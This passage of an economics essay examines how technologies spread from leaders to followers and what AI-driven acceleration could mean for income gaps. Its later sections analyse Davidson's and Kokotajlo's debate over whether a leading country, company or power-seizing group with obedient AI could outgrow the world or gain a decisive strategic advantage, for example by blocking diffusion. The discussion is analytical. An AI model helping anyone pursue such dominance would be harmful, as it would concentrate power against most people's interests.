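Another way to look for copying is to measure how much of a country's growth came from inputs and how much from productivity, since copied methods should raise productivity. Verma (2024) does this and finds that physical and human capital (equipment, buildings, education and health) were the main drivers of income convergence since 2000. At first glance, this counts against copying as an explanation, because it suggests that poor countries gained mostly by investing.

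Growth accounting does not cleanly separate the contribution of capital from that of better methods. Suppose a country adopts better methods and its productivity, in the sense used in the Solow model, rises by 10%. Investment becomes more rewarding, so over time its capital and output also rise by 10%. With capital's share at one third, the standard accounting attributes a third of the growth to capital, although better methods caused all of it. New equipment also often brings new methods. On the other hand, a country can build roads and schools for decades without learning much from abroad, and the accounts cannot distinguish this from investment that followed a copied method.

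Gaps in levels present a similar difficulty. Economists have traditionally found that inputs explain about 30% of the differences in output per worker between countries, and have attributed the rest to productivity. Schoellman's forthcoming review, *Accounting for Cross-Country Income Differences Revisited*, raises the share for inputs to 55–70%, mostly because economists now measure human capital better. That leaves 30–45% of the gap for methods, management and everything else.

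If this estimate is right, copying methods alone would close less than half of a typical gap, and the follower would also have to train its people. Skills matter both directly and because a country needs them to copy methods. The need for training would matter less if a follower could obtain skills as easily as methods, but no country can.

Work on capital points to a different conclusion from Verma's. The LessWrong essay cites a 2006 study by Kieran McQuinn and Karl Whelan that looked at the ratio of capital to output instead of income. They found that countries closed about 7% of the distance to their long-run ratio each year, or half of it in about ten years. A shortage of machines relative to output therefore seems to correct itself fairly quickly. Income gaps that last for generations must then come mostly from something that changes more slowly, such as productivity, skills or low rates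 of saving.

Manufacturing is worth examining separately because factories in different countries often make the same products and compete in the same markets. Dani Rodrik reported in 2013 that labour productivity in manufacturing converged unconditionally, at roughly 2–3% a year, even in decades when overall incomes did not converge. Rodrik attributed the contrast to the small share of workers that factories employ in poor countries, which limits how much catch-up in manufacturing raises average incomes.

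This is the strongest sign in the country data that followers can copy quickly where they are exposed to foreign competitors and customers. But Herrendorf and colleagues (2026), in *Unconditional Convergence in Manufacturing*, point out that the United Nations industrial statistics cover only manufacturing, so they cannot be used to tell whether other industries would show the same pattern. The statistics also mostly leave out small, unregistered workshops, which employ a large share of manufacturing workers in poor countries. Rodrik's rate may therefore apply to the factories best able to copy, while the workshops learn much more slowly.

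## What the record of technologies and firms shows

National growth figures reflect investment, commodity booms and wars as well as copying. Economists have studied copying more directly by using two centuries of data to track when individual technologies first reached each country and how much the country then used them. They have also made related comparisons between firms.

### When a technology arrives and how much people use it

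*If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017) covers 25 technologies in 139 countries, from the mule spindle of 1779 to the internet, which they date to 1983. For each technology, they tracked use relative to the size of the economy, such as telephone lines per unit of GDP. The curves have much the same shape in every country, with use rising steeply at first and then levelling off. A country's adoption lag is the time between a technology's invention and the start of the country's curve, so even leading countries have one. The height at which the curve levels off measures how intensively the country uses the technology.

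The bend in a country's adoption curve helps distinguish a late start from a low level of use. Suppose two countries have equally few telephones for their income. If use in one is growing fast but at a slower rate each year, that country probably adopted telephones recently. If use in the other has been flat for decades, it adopted them long ago and makes little use of them.

The average adoption lag was 130 years for spindles, 49 for the telephone, 14 for personal computers and 6 for the internet. Lags fell faster in non-Western countries than in Western ones, a group of rich countries in which Comin and Mestieri include Japan. But the gap in use widened. On their trend lines, non-Western countries used technologies invented in 1820 a little over half as intensively as Western countries did, and those invented in 1983 about a quarter as intensively.

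The next table shows what these trends imply for income in their growth model. Each row gives the result if every technology spreads as technologies of that date did and the frontier grows 2% a year.

| Date of invention | Extra lag outside the West | Use relative to the West | Income gap from late arrival | Income gap from lower use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1820 | 42 years | 55% | 2.3 times | 2.4 times |
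| 1900 | 14 years | 37% | 1.3 times | 4.2 times |
| 1983 | 3 years | 24% | 1.07 times | 7.5 times |

Late arrival and low use cost about the same for the technologies of 1820. For those of 1983, almost the whole gap comes from low use. (The income gap is larger than the gap in use because, in the model, lower output also means fewer inputs for further production.)

The average Western income was 1.9 times the average elsewhere in 1820 and 7.2 times in 2000, so the ratio grew by a factor of 3.9 (calculated before rounding). When Comin and Mestieri put their estimated adoption lags and intensities of use into the model, the ratio grew by a factor of 2.95, or about 75% of the actual figure. Lags explain half of the simulated divergence in the nineteenth century. A 42-year delay made little difference to relative incomes while the frontier grew 0.2% a year, but it made a large difference once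 industrialisation had raised that rate to 2%. In the twentieth century, shorter lags narrowed the income gap, while growing differences in intensity of use widened it. If relative use had stayed at its early level, relative incomes in 2000 would have been about the same as in 1820.

These results don't explain why use diverged. Intensity is the difference in use that remains after the estimates account for income and timing, so it could reflect taxes, scarce credit, a lack of roads for cars, or firms that cannot use the technology profitably. The method also assumes that the curves bend the same way in every country. Comin and Mestieri could not reject this in 94% of the cases they tested, but they discarded about a third of their country–technology pairs because the estimated lags were implausible or imprecise.

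The simulation also assumes that the gap in use stopped widening in 1983, which guarantees that all countries eventually grow at the same rate. Before then, non-Western countries tended to use each year's new technologies about 0.5% less intensively, relative to the West, than the previous year's. If that trend had continued, the model implies that they would eventually grow about 0.7 percentage points a year more slowly than the West, and the income gap would compound however soon new technologies arrived.

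### Technical books in Japanese

A technology can be available in a country where hardly anyone can read an explanation of how it works. Ishikawa Masatatsu, who founded Japan's first modern cotton mill in the 1860s, could not read the English book on spinning that his lord showed him. The lord sent it to Nagasaki to be translated into Dutch, which Ishikawa knew, and the translation took a year.

In *Codification, Technology Absorption, and the Globalization of the Industrial Revolution*, Juhász, Sakabe and Weinstein (2025) searched library catalogues in 33 languages to measure how much technical knowledge people could read in their own language. In 1870, 84% of technical books were in English, French, German or Italian. Someone who could read only Arabic had 71 to choose from, and Japanese readers were not much better off.

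The Japanese government then paid for a large translation effort. Translators first had to agree on words for things that Japanese had no name for. "Telegraph", for example, became *denshin*, from the characters for "electric" and "message". Government dictionaries in 1862 and 1871 helped settle the vocabulary. Private publishers had little reason to produce translations because rivals could paraphrase and sell them. Government employees made up 74% of the technical translators whom Juhász and colleagues could identify. The national library's stock of technical books in Japanese rose from 706 in 1880 to 2,823 in 1890. Manufactured goods rose from about a fifth of Japan's exports in 1883 to about 60% in 1896.

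Much else changed in Japan in these years, so Juhász and colleagues compared industries that had a lot to learn from British technology with industries that had little. They measured how much each industry had to learn by how closely the wording of its English technical manuals matched that of British patents from 1780 to 1852. Textile yarn scored highest and lead lowest. The measure doesn't depend on what the Japanese chose to translate, so it wouldn't be skewed if translators favoured industries that were already doing well.

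In Japan, an industry that scored one standard deviation higher had export growth about 12 percentage points a year faster between the early 1880s and the late 1900s. Its productivity grew 1.2 points a year faster, which adds up to about 35% over 25 years. Exports respond more strongly because foreign buyers switch to a cheaper supplier. The productivity figure is inferred from trade flows, since factory records don't exist for so many industries.

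The timing supports this explanation. Between 1875 and 1880, exports grew more slowly in the high-scoring industries than in the rest. The relationship reversed around 1890 and was clearly positive by 1895. That was 37 years after Japan opened to trade but only a few years after the surge in technical books.

The comparison with other countries is less convincing. In regions that did not speak one of the four leading technical languages, a one-standard-deviation higher score was associated with export growth about 7 points a year slower. In regions that did speak one, it was associated with growth about 1 point faster, far below the 12 points in Japan. Juhász and colleagues suggest that Japan, as a latecomer, had more to learn. This is plausible but hard to test with only one such country.

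It is also hard to separate the effect of the books from the effects of schooling and foreign instruction. Japan made elementary schooling compulsory in 1872, so the first pupils were reaching working age in the 1880s, as the books appeared. The government also hired 2,400 foreign instructors and advisers, who could teach the practical skills that manuals leave out. By 1910, output per unit of capital was 96% of Britain's in Japan's modern spinning mills and 98% in its weaving mills, compared with 79% and 66% in China's.

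China had about 1,000 technical books in Chinese in 1950 and, after a translation campaign much like Japan's, more than 30,000 by the early 1960s. But income per head in 1961 was barely higher than in 1950, and growth did not pick up until after 1976. Juhász and colleagues blame Mao's economic policies and conclude that written knowledge is necessary for this kind of growth but not sufficient.

### Productivity gaps between firms

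In 2004 the economist Chad Syverson found that, within narrowly defined American manufacturing industries, plants at the 90th percentile of productivity produced more than four times as much per worker as plants at the 10th. Firms in one country share a language and a legal system, and can hire each other's workers. If differences in language and law, or limits on hiring, were the main obstacles to copying, the gaps between such firms should be small.

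In *The Best versus the Rest*, Andrews, Criscuolo and Gal (2019) used company accounts from 24 rich countries to examine whether such gaps are growing. They defined the frontier as the most productive 5% of firms in each industry across all 24 countries. From 2001 to 2013, output per worker at the frontier grew 2.8% a year in manufacturing and 3.6% in services. Among all other firms, it grew 0.6% and 0.4% a year. The ratio of frontier firms' output per worker to that of other firms therefore rose by about 30% in manufacturing and 47% in services over the twelve years.

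The firms at the frontier keep changing. In services, 48% of frontier firms in 2001–2003 had been there a year earlier, compared with 55% in 2011–2013. The growing gap is therefore mostly between positions in the ranking, and a firm in the top 5% one year may well drop out the next. Still, the rise in this share suggests that the top has become harder to enter.

Andrews and colleagues also estimated how much faster a firm grows when it is further behind, which is the closest figure in these data to the copying rate φ. In the late 1990s, firms closed about 14.7% of their logarithmic distance to the frontier each year. By 2010–2014 this had fallen to 10.6%. Both figures probably overstate copying, because a firm that has one bad year looks far from the frontier and then recovers without copying anyone.

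Even so, the fall in the copying rate may matter a good deal. In their data, a typical firm's productivity moves up or down by about 25% a year. If these movements are random, a rough calculation puts the long-run productivity ratio between the top 5% and the rest at about 2.8 when firms close 14.7% of the distance each year, and about 3.4 when they close 10.6%. The gap would stop growing once it reached that ratio, as in the Nelson–Phelps model, unless the copying rate kept falling or the random movements kept getting larger.

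### Other explanations for the growing gap

Company accounts record revenue, not physical output, so a firm that raises its prices can look more productive. Andrews and colleagues therefore estimated each firm's markup, the amount by which its price exceeds its cost of producing one more unit. Rising markups at the frontier explained less than a third of the divergence in services and little in manufacturing. After correcting for markups, they found an even larger fall in the estimated rate of catch-up, from 19% to 10% a year.

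Unmeasured investment is harder to rule out. Accounts include some software and research but leave out much of what firms spend on training, brands and better organisation. If leading firms have increased this spending faster than others, some of their apparent productivity gain is a return on investment that followers would also have to make. The data also omit small firms and cover mostly listed companies in the United States.

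The gap might also be growing because leaders are improving faster, while others copy as well as they did before. It grew fastest in data services, where a firm can serve more customers at almost no extra cost and the largest firm often attracts more users because of its size. But Andrews and colleagues found that overall productivity growth was weaker in industries where the gap grew faster, whereas faster innovation by leaders would, by itself, have raised it. They also found that gaps grew more in service industries where governments had done less to open markets to competition. They attribute about 40% of the divergence in these industries to slow reform, which suggests that many followers lacked both the means and a reason to copy.

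Since the 1980s, American industries have become more concentrated, profits and markups have risen, workers' share of income has fallen, and fewer new firms have started. Akcigit and Ates (2020), in *Slowing Business Dynamism and Productivity Growth in the United States*, argue that slower diffusion explains much of this, as well as the productivity gap. In their model, two firms compete in each industry, and the one with the better technology supplies the whole market. The other has some chance each year of picking up the leader's technology. If that chance falls, more industries have one firm securely ahead, and most of these trends follow.

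The effect on growth changes over time. At first, evenly matched firms innovate more, because a lead would last longer. As more industries gain a secure leader, fewer firms are evenly matched and growth slows. Akcigit and Ates see a similar pattern in American productivity, which grew quickly from the mid-1990s to the mid-2000s and slowly afterwards. *What Happened to US Business Dynamism?* (Akcigit and Ates, 2023) compares several possible causes in a larger version of the model and finds that slower diffusion matters most.

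Akcigit and Ates infer this fall in diffusion from how well it fits the other trends, rather than observing it directly. Other economists attribute the decline in new firms to slower workforce growth or a shortage of good ideas that are easy to find. Akcigit and Ates also suggest more broadly that anything that shields leaders from competition could have similar effects. They find that patents have become concentrated in the firms that already hold the most, and that inventors who move to large established firms earn more but produce fewer and less important inventions. Both findings are consistent with leaders getting better at keeping methods to themselves, in which case followers may be as good at learning as before.

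### Two copying rates instead of one

Andrews and colleagues connect their results to Comin and Mestieri's. New technologies reach each country sooner, but many firms within it don't adopt them, which would lower the country's average intensity of use. The single copying rate in Nelson and Phelps's equation therefore combines getting access to a method with learning to use it productively, and these can happen at very different speeds.

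Suppose a follower that invents nothing gains access to a fraction φ<sub>access</sub> of the methods it lacks each year, and learns to use a fraction φ<sub>use</sub> of those it has access to but has not yet mastered. Applying the Nelson–Phelps rule to each step gives a steady-state gap of

$$\frac{T}{A} = \left(1 + \frac{g}{\varphi_{\text{access}}}\right)\left(1 + \frac{g}{\varphi_{\text{use}}}\right).$$

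If the frontier grows 3% a year, φ<sub>access</sub> is 20% and φ<sub>use</sub> is 5%, the leader ends up 1.84 times as productive as the follower. Instant access to every method would reduce this only to 1.6. Doubling φ<sub>use</sub> to 10% would reduce it to about 1.5, even if access stayed the same.

An estimate of φ based on how soon methods reach followers will therefore be too high if learning to use them takes longer. Even an estimate that allows for learning time may be too optimistic, because it assumes that followers eventually master everything they have access to. Comin and Mestieri find that some countries still use a technology much less than the leaders do, decades after getting it. Earlier access would do little to close that part of the gap.

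## What happens when the frontier speeds up

New technologies now reach poorer countries within a few years instead of decades. But the gap a delay creates also depends on how far the frontier moves during the delay. If a follower is always *L* years behind, as in the constant-lag model, the frontier leads by a factor of $e^{gL}$, where *g* is the frontier's growth rate.

With a ten-year lag and growth of 2% a year, that factor is 1.2. At 18% a year, the growth rate of Korinek and Suh's fully automated economy, it is 6. To keep the factor at 1.2, the follower would have to cut its lag from ten years to about 13 months.

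| Frontier's growth rate | Frontier ÷ follower, ten-year lag | Lag that keeps the ratio at 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.2 | 10 years |
| 5% | 1.6 | 4 years |
| 10% | 2.7 | 2 years |
| 18% | 6.0 | 13 months |
| 30% | 20 | 8 months |

Even at 18%, this gap does not compound. It widens only while the frontier's growth rate is rising and for ten years afterwards, by which time the follower's growth has also reached 18% and the ratio stays at 6. If the frontier's growth rate kept rising without limit, though, the same ten-year lag would produce a larger ratio every year.

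### When copying does not speed up

The result is similar in the Nelson–Phelps model, where the steady-state gap is 1 + *d*/φ. The gap is 1.2 when the growth difference *d* is 1 percentage point and the copying rate φ is 5% a year. Suppose the frontier's growth rate rises tenfold, from 3% to 30%, and the follower's own rate rises from 2% to 20%. The growth difference is then 10 points. If φ stays at 5%, the leader ends up 3 times as productive as the follower. If φ also rises tenfold, the gap still settles at 1.2, but ten times as fast.

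The logistic version, in which copying never adds more than φ to the follower's growth, is harsher:

| Copying rate after growth rates rise tenfold | Follower's long-run share of frontier productivity, original version | Logistic version |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (unchanged) | 33% | falls towards zero |
| 10% | 50% | falls towards zero |
| 20% | 67% | 50% |
| 50% (also tenfold) | 83% | 80% |

A follower that had settled at 80% of the frontier's productivity could therefore start falling further and further behind, even if its schools and firms got no worse. If φ stayed at 5%, its productivity relative to the frontier would eventually halve about every 14 years.

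A follower's lag can shrink even as the productivity gap widens, so a shorter lag doesn't prove that the follower is keeping up. In the original version, a follower is about six years behind when the productivity ratio is 1.2 and growth is 3%, but less than four years behind when the ratio is 3 and growth is 30%.

Some parts of copying will probably speed up more than others. In the earlier example, the follower got access to new methods at a rate of 20% a year and learned to use them at 5% a year, and the leader was 1.84 times as productive as the follower. If the frontier's growth and the follower's access both became ten times faster but learning did not, the leader would end up about 8 times as productive.

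Imam and Temple (2026), in *Relative Development and the Intelligence Divide*, argue that AI's effect on poorer countries depends mainly on this second step. AI that makes skilled workers more productive moves the frontier, and it helps most where skilled workers and capable firms already exist. AI that helps a firm diagnose a fault or adapt a foreign process to local conditions would raise the copying rate. They give the example of mobile phones in Kerala, India, which helped fishermen because a lack of information had been holding them back. With phones, the fishermen could compare prices at different markets before landing their catch.

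The past record suggests this kind of learning is slow. Imam and Temple sort countries into four groups by productivity relative to the United States, and estimate that leaving the lowest group takes 44 years on average, compared with 16 years for the lowest group in capital per worker. Countries with below-median schooling and skills take an average of 79 years to leave the lowest productivity group, compared with 28 years for the rest. These figures do not show that schooling caused the difference. They also come from a period before modern AI, so they are a baseline for φ if AI does not change it.

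### A model of delayed automation

Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026) quantifies a scenario in which developing countries get the full benefit of AI, but late. Its author, Rafael Latham-Proença, makes grants at Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, to speed up catch-up growth.

In the central scenario, frontier economies automate all the work people still do over 15 years, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again when only the hardest tasks are left. Growth at the frontier rises from 2% a year to 18%, a figure from Korinek and Suh. Developing countries go through the same transition ten years later.

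The model compares two paths for the same developing countries, one with the lag and one without. Write *b*(*t*) for the boost, meaning the growth that AI adds to the ordinary rate in year *t*. The technical note, *Catch-up growth after AI* (Latham-Proença, 2026), shows that the ratio of incomes on the two paths is

$$\frac{y_{\text{no lag}}}{y_{\text{lag}}} = \exp\left(\int_{t-L}^{t} b(s)\,ds\right).$$

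This is the boost that the countries without a lag have had and the delayed ones are still waiting for. After 25 years both paths have the full boost of 16 percentage points, and the delayed path has missed ten years of it. The ratio is then $e^{1.6}$, or 4.95, so incomes are about a fifth of what they would have been. (The simple formula gave 6 because it counts all of the frontier's growth, including the 2% that would have happened anyway.)

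The delayed countries still become much richer. With the note's settings, income per person in low- and middle-income countries outside China rises from $4,200 to roughly $22,000 in 25 years. Without the lag, it would reach about $108,000.

The result is very sensitive to how much work machines end up doing and how long the lag lasts. The final growth rates in the next table come from the note, and the ratios are calculated from the formula.

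| Share of people's remaining work automated | Final growth rate | Ratio, 5-year lag | Ratio, 10-year lag | Ratio, 20-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7.7% | 1.3 | 1.8 | 3.1 |
| 75% | 12.1% | 1.7 | 2.7 | 7.5 |
| 100% | 18% | 2.2 | 5.0 | 25 |

### Where the ten years come from

In the model, a firm automates a task when a machine can do it more cheaply than a person. Coefficient Giving's example is a robot that costs $50,000 a year to own and run. It saves money in Seattle if it replaces a worker who costs $65,000, but not in Lilongwe, Malawi, if it replaces one who costs $2,000. Machines also cost more to use where interest rates are high, power is unreliable and engineers are scarce.

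If machine costs halve every *h* years, and the ratio of machine costs to labour costs is *c* times less favourable in the poorer country, the lag is

$$L = h \log_2 c.$$

If costs halve every three years, a tenfold disadvantage means a lag of ten years. In Comin and Mestieri's data, computers and mobile phones took six to eight years to spread from early to late adopters. Latham-Proença adds a few years for low use and reaches the same ten-year figure.

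The formula makes fast progress less alarming because whatever makes machine costs fall faster shortens the frontier's transition and the follower's lag in the same proportion. If costs halved every year instead of every three, the transition would take 5 years and the lag would be 3.3. With the final growth rate still at 18%, the income ratio would be 1.7 instead of 4.95. A very fast transition combined with a ten-year lag is therefore hard to get from this model, as acknowledged in the note. Something other than machine costs would have to hold the follower back, such as a shortage of electricity or managers.

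The model also doesn't make adoption faster when the backlog is larger. Nelson and Phelps rejected a fixed lag because it leaves out this effect. A country that could raise its income fivefold by adopting existing machines would have a much stronger reason to hurry than any country has had before, and foreign investors would have a reason to help. According to the technical note, this would speed up adoption where incentives are the problem, but would probably do little where the problem is capacity, or where high-wage countries outbid everyone else for a limited supply of machines.

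### Objections to the model

The most basic objection is that the boom may never come. IMF researchers, in an article distributed by the news agency IPS (2026), estimate that at current levels of preparedness AI will add a total of just 0.2% to sub-Saharan Africa's GDP over the next decade, which is tiny beside a boost of 16 points a year. But the two figures aren't directly comparable, because the 18% describes an economy in which machines already do everything. Coefficient Giving presents the exercise as conditional on machines reaching that point, and concedes that it matters much less if robots cannot do most physical work. Poor countries could then specialise in the work that machines leave to people.

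A second group of critics expects AI to speed its own adoption. A chemical plant in Nigeria that cannot find engineers, for example, might get engineering advice from a chatbot. Latham-Proença hopes so, but doubts that advice can make up for missing machinery, finance and power. Trade might also spread the boom, as frontier economies buy more from other countries. Latham-Proença expects this to help mainly countries that export minerals and energy or attract tourists, because automated factories at the frontier would compete with low-wage factories elsewhere.

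Rasmus Andersen, who commented on a draft, thought the model was too optimistic. Many countries never completed earlier transitions, and electricity still does not reach everyone. The few that caught up usually began with low-wage manufacturing for export and reinvested the earnings. AI could close off that route by automating the factory jobs. Latham-Proença agrees that assuming a pure delay is probably too optimistic. A country that never automated as fully as the frontier would have a permanently lower growth rate, so its income gap would compound.

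Long-run shares depend mostly on what happens after year 25. If growth stays at 18% everywhere, the fivefold gap is permanent. If the boom fades, the delayed countries keep growing quickly after the frontier has slowed, and the gap closes. The gap would also close if the delayed countries could copy freely usable ideas faster than the frontier produced them. Coefficient Giving is reluctant to count on this because so much of the gain comes from expensive machines. In the remaining case, the frontier's growth never stops accelerating.

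### Growth that accelerates with size

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay by Tom Davidson, takes up that last case. If AI and robots can do all work, an economy can build its own workforce, as in Korinek and Suh's model. Together with better technology, this could make growth speed up as the economy gets larger. Davidson uses a simple equation for it,

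$$\frac{dY}{dt} = kY^2,$$

so that the growth rate, *kY*, is proportional to output. A country that is 50% larger than another also grows 50% faster, which makes it larger still. With ordinary exponential growth, by contrast, the two would stay in the same proportion.

By the lag formula, a country with 50% more output is about 14 years ahead at 3% growth. If both countries follow the same accelerating path, it stays 14 years ahead. Once output doubles every two years, 14 years is seven doublings, so the leader produces 128 times as much as the other country, or over 99% of their joint output. Davidson thinks doubling times could eventually be far shorter than two years. The equation for accelerating growth cannot hold for long, because it reaches infinite output at a finite date, but the argument only requires growth to become very fast before it reaches a limit.

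Trade weakens the argument because countries that trade freely grow as one large economy, so their growth depends on the size of the whole trading bloc. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it stopped trading with other countries, they could trade with one another and outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs more than 50% of world output to outgrow everyone else by this route.

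Davidson finds it plausible that a leader in AI would pass this threshold. Britain's share of world output rose about eightfold between 1500 and 1900, and an eightfold rise in American output relative to everyone else's would give the United States about 72% of world output. The comparison is loose, since Britain started from 1% and took four centuries. But the United States and its main allies together already produce slightly more than half.

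No country is self-sufficient, either. Advanced chips depend on machines from the Dutch company ASML and on suppliers in many other countries, and a sudden break in trade might cut output everywhere to a third of its previous level. Davidson thinks a determined leader could bear this. If everyone's output fell in the same proportion, the leader would keep its majority of world output, and very fast growth would soon make up the loss. The leader could also loosen its ties gradually, or threaten a break to negotiate better terms.

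Davidson finds diffusion the strongest objection. Rivals can take apart a robot or a phone, and they can learn where to look just from hearing that a method works. Davidson also expects the leading country's own companies to spread its technology. AI can supply designs and instructions, but most of the world's factories and workers would be in other countries. For example, American AI companies would earn a great deal by helping German manufacturers build robots in Germany, and those robots would then build the next generation there.

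This would move production abroad, but perhaps not the income from it. An AI company without competitors could charge manufacturers nearly the full value of its help, while competition between AI companies would leave manufacturers more of the gain. The leader's firms might also buy the factories over time.

### Whether copying speeds up too

Davidson's case for diffusion depends on copying speeding up along with invention. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, has argued for years that much of that copying would not speed up.

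Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, assumed that AI would bring something like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder take over the world. Kokotajlo argued that a 30-year technological lead would have been enough at several points since the Industrial Revolution, because a fleet could often destroy all the world's ships from a generation earlier. If progress were 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of 4 months to 3 years would be enough.

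Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that a leading AI project could keep its own discoveries secret while using everyone else's published ones, so it could pull ahead without inventing more than the rest of the world combined. Leaks and spying would not become 10 or 100 times faster, because people and institutions would still work at their usual pace. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bomb, and still needed four more years to build its own. Britain had failed to keep its early industrial technology at home, but Kokotajlo thought a single AI project would leak much less than an entire economy. He thought there was at least a 30% chance that one project could gain a decisive advantage in such a world.

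Kokotajlo later found a mistake in this argument and withdrew it in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. He had treated a lead in ideas as a lead in time. Suppose a project has 30 secret ideas that its rival lacks. If the rival gains 10 new ideas a year, it needs three years to reach the leader's present position. If general progress speeds up and the rival gains 100 a year, it needs less than four months. The lead in time shrinks by 90% even if no ideas leak.

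The review compares two projects that rely only on their own discoveries to identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. As the cars accelerate, the distance between them grows, but the second stays three seconds behind. If the leader instead gets 90% of its new ideas from public research, it is as if most of the acceleration came from a wind that pushes both cars. The distance then grows a little, and the time between them falls sharply.

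A project that contributes little to overall progress would find it very hard to keep a three-year lead through the acceleration. In his review, Kokotajlo judges this about as hard as stretching a 3-year lead into a 30-year one during the twentieth century. A project that did 30% of the important research itself might still keep its lead. This correction gives a reason for *L* in the lag formula to fall as *g* rises, even if spying and reverse engineering stay as slow as they are now, but only for followers who share in the acceleration.

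In an online exchange with Davidson about the 2025 essay, Kokotajlo argued that if one country's research ran at 100 times the normal speed, engineers elsewhere would still need months or years to reverse-engineer its products, which would be obsolete by then. He added that leaks would become rarer once AI systems did the research, because few people would know the secrets and a human spy could not join the team.

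Davidson replied that AI should speed up copying at least as much as invention. A copier starts with clues that the inventor lacked, such as the product itself, and can use its own AI to study them. In his view, spying and hacking account for only a small part of diffusion anyway, compared with selling products and publishing results.

If a follower today takes two years to copy a product and the frontier grows at 2% a year, the follower is roughly 4% behind. If the frontier grew 100 times faster and copying still took two years, the frontier would be about 55 times as productive as the follower. If copying also became 10 times faster, the frontier would be about 1.5 times as productive, and if copying became 100 times faster, the follower would again be only about 4% behind.

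The two had different followers in mind. Davidson had assumed that other countries would have AI nearly as good as the leader's, and Kokotajlo agreed that copying might then speed up almost as much as invention. Kokotajlo was thinking of a leader whose rivals had much weaker AI, or none, during the critical months. Davidson accepted that a country using AI six months behind the frontier might well be too slow during a very fast burst of AI progress.

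Davidson and Kokotajlo still disagreed about what would follow. Davidson expects progress in AI software to run into limits, so followers would have roughly equal AI years before the slower work of building robots and factories was finished. Kokotajlo expects the two phases to overlap, so the leader would already own more than half of the capital that mattered by the time others had comparable AI. The outcome depends largely on how fast robots and factories can multiply. A six-month head start would give the leader 1.4 times as many as a follower if they double every year, and 64 times as many if they double every month.

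Followers might also rent the leader's AI instead of building their own. An American AI company has good reason to sell to a German firm that wants to copy another American company's robot, but much less reason if the robot is its own. So Davidson's position is stronger when several companies sell frontier AI, and Kokotajlo's is stronger when one company has a monopoly and uses its AI to make everything else. The lags between AI developers therefore matter more to this dispute than the lags between countries.

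### What it would take to block copying

A leader could try to lower φ on purpose. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) illustrates how much a follower might lose, using a model of two rival AI programmes. The follower advances through its own research and by absorbing 10.6% of its distance from the leader each month. At the start, it is six months behind and gets 81% of its progress from the leader's work. Without diffusion, its initial speed would be about a fifth as high.

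Gan inferred the 81% from a scenario rather than measuring it. Following the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that Kokotajlo leads, Gan assumes that a follower six months behind would need about 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped. A follower that did all its own research would need only about six. The extra time implies that the first follower had been relying heavily on copying, and there is less left to copy as the gap closes. In a simpler version of the model, a lead of eight months instead of six lowers the share to 58%, and a lead of four raises it to 94%.

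Gan finds that when research speeds are steady, the gap settles at the difference between the leader's speed and the follower's own speed, divided by the diffusion rate. This is the Nelson–Phelps result for a gap measured as a distance instead of a ratio. A leader that halved the diffusion rate would double the gap. If it cut the rate to zero, the gap would keep growing as long as its research was faster than the follower's.

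For a whole country, this would be difficult and expensive. Davidson points out that a profitable sale abroad benefits the seller and the buyer, but also teaches the buyer's country something about how to make the product, which the seller has no reason to care about. The government would have to ban such sales or charge foreigners for what they learn. It would also have to guard against hackers and spies, and keep buyers from taking its products apart. These measures would make the country poorer in the short run than if it traded freely, and many of its citizens would object to shutting out friendly democracies.

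Davidson sees two ways that trade or technology might be withheld. A small group that had seized power, and used obedient AI to run the government and economy, could block trade without persuading anyone. Or a bloc of allies could agree to keep its technology from rivals on security grounds. American export controls on AI chips are already a step in this direction, and the bloc could extend them to AI itself. But the bloc's members may fear that a majority of them will later do the same to the rest. If 51 of 100 equal members can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can outgrow the other 25. A shared ideology or binding commitments might reassure the members.

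A single company could coordinate more easily than a country, but it would start with much less capital. Davidson supposes that a company with a monopoly on frontier AI acquires $1 trillion of equipment and has nine months before competitors catch up. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion of productive capital, so to match that in nine months, the company's equipment would have to double every month. Davidson thinks this is unlikely, but less so if the company's AI had already improved far beyond human level.

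A country that produced 90% of world output for a time could make its advantage last by claiming energy and materials in space, where far more energy is available because less than a billionth of the Sun's output reaches the Earth. Technology presumably has limits, and once the leader reached them, others could catch up. Even if the leader had claimed only 90% of the resources in space, in line with its share of world output, it could keep that share after everyone else had learned the same methods.

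## How fast methods spread between AI developers

The best AI models that anyone can download are roughly half a year behind the best models on sale. By comparison, Comin and Mestieri found an average adoption lag of six years for the internet. AI developers evidently copy one another quickly, though estimates of the followers' lag range from a couple of weeks to ten months.

Most of these estimates compare open-weight models with closed ones. Developers of open-weight models publish the parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, so anyone can run or modify the models. Developers of closed models keep the parameters private and sell access. The leading closed models come from the American companies OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In 2026 the best open-weight models come from Chinese companies such as Moonshot AI, DeepSeek and Z.ai, so the lag between open and closed models is about the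 same as the lag between Chinese and American ones.

### Measuring the lag

The research group Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models lagged the best models of any kind by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. Epoch combines the results of many tests into a single capability score. For each day in that period, it took the open-weight model with the highest score and found the last date on which the best model of any kind had not been significantly better. This rule is lenient, because an open model counts as having caught up if it scores higher in just 5% of random resamplings of the test results. When Epoch required the open model's actual score to be higher, the average lag rose to six months.

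Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, for example, scored 151.6 when it came out in April 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5 had scored 150.0 in August 2025 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro 153.5 in November, so on scores alone Kimi K2.6 was five to eight months behind. Because the margins of error are several points wide, the lenient rule can also match Kimi K2.6 with later models.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on its release and put it about eight months behind the frontier. Part of the difference from Epoch's figure may come from the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, finds a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to do well on questions they have seen, so the private tests are probably the better guide. Epoch says its own estimate may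 be too low for the same reason.

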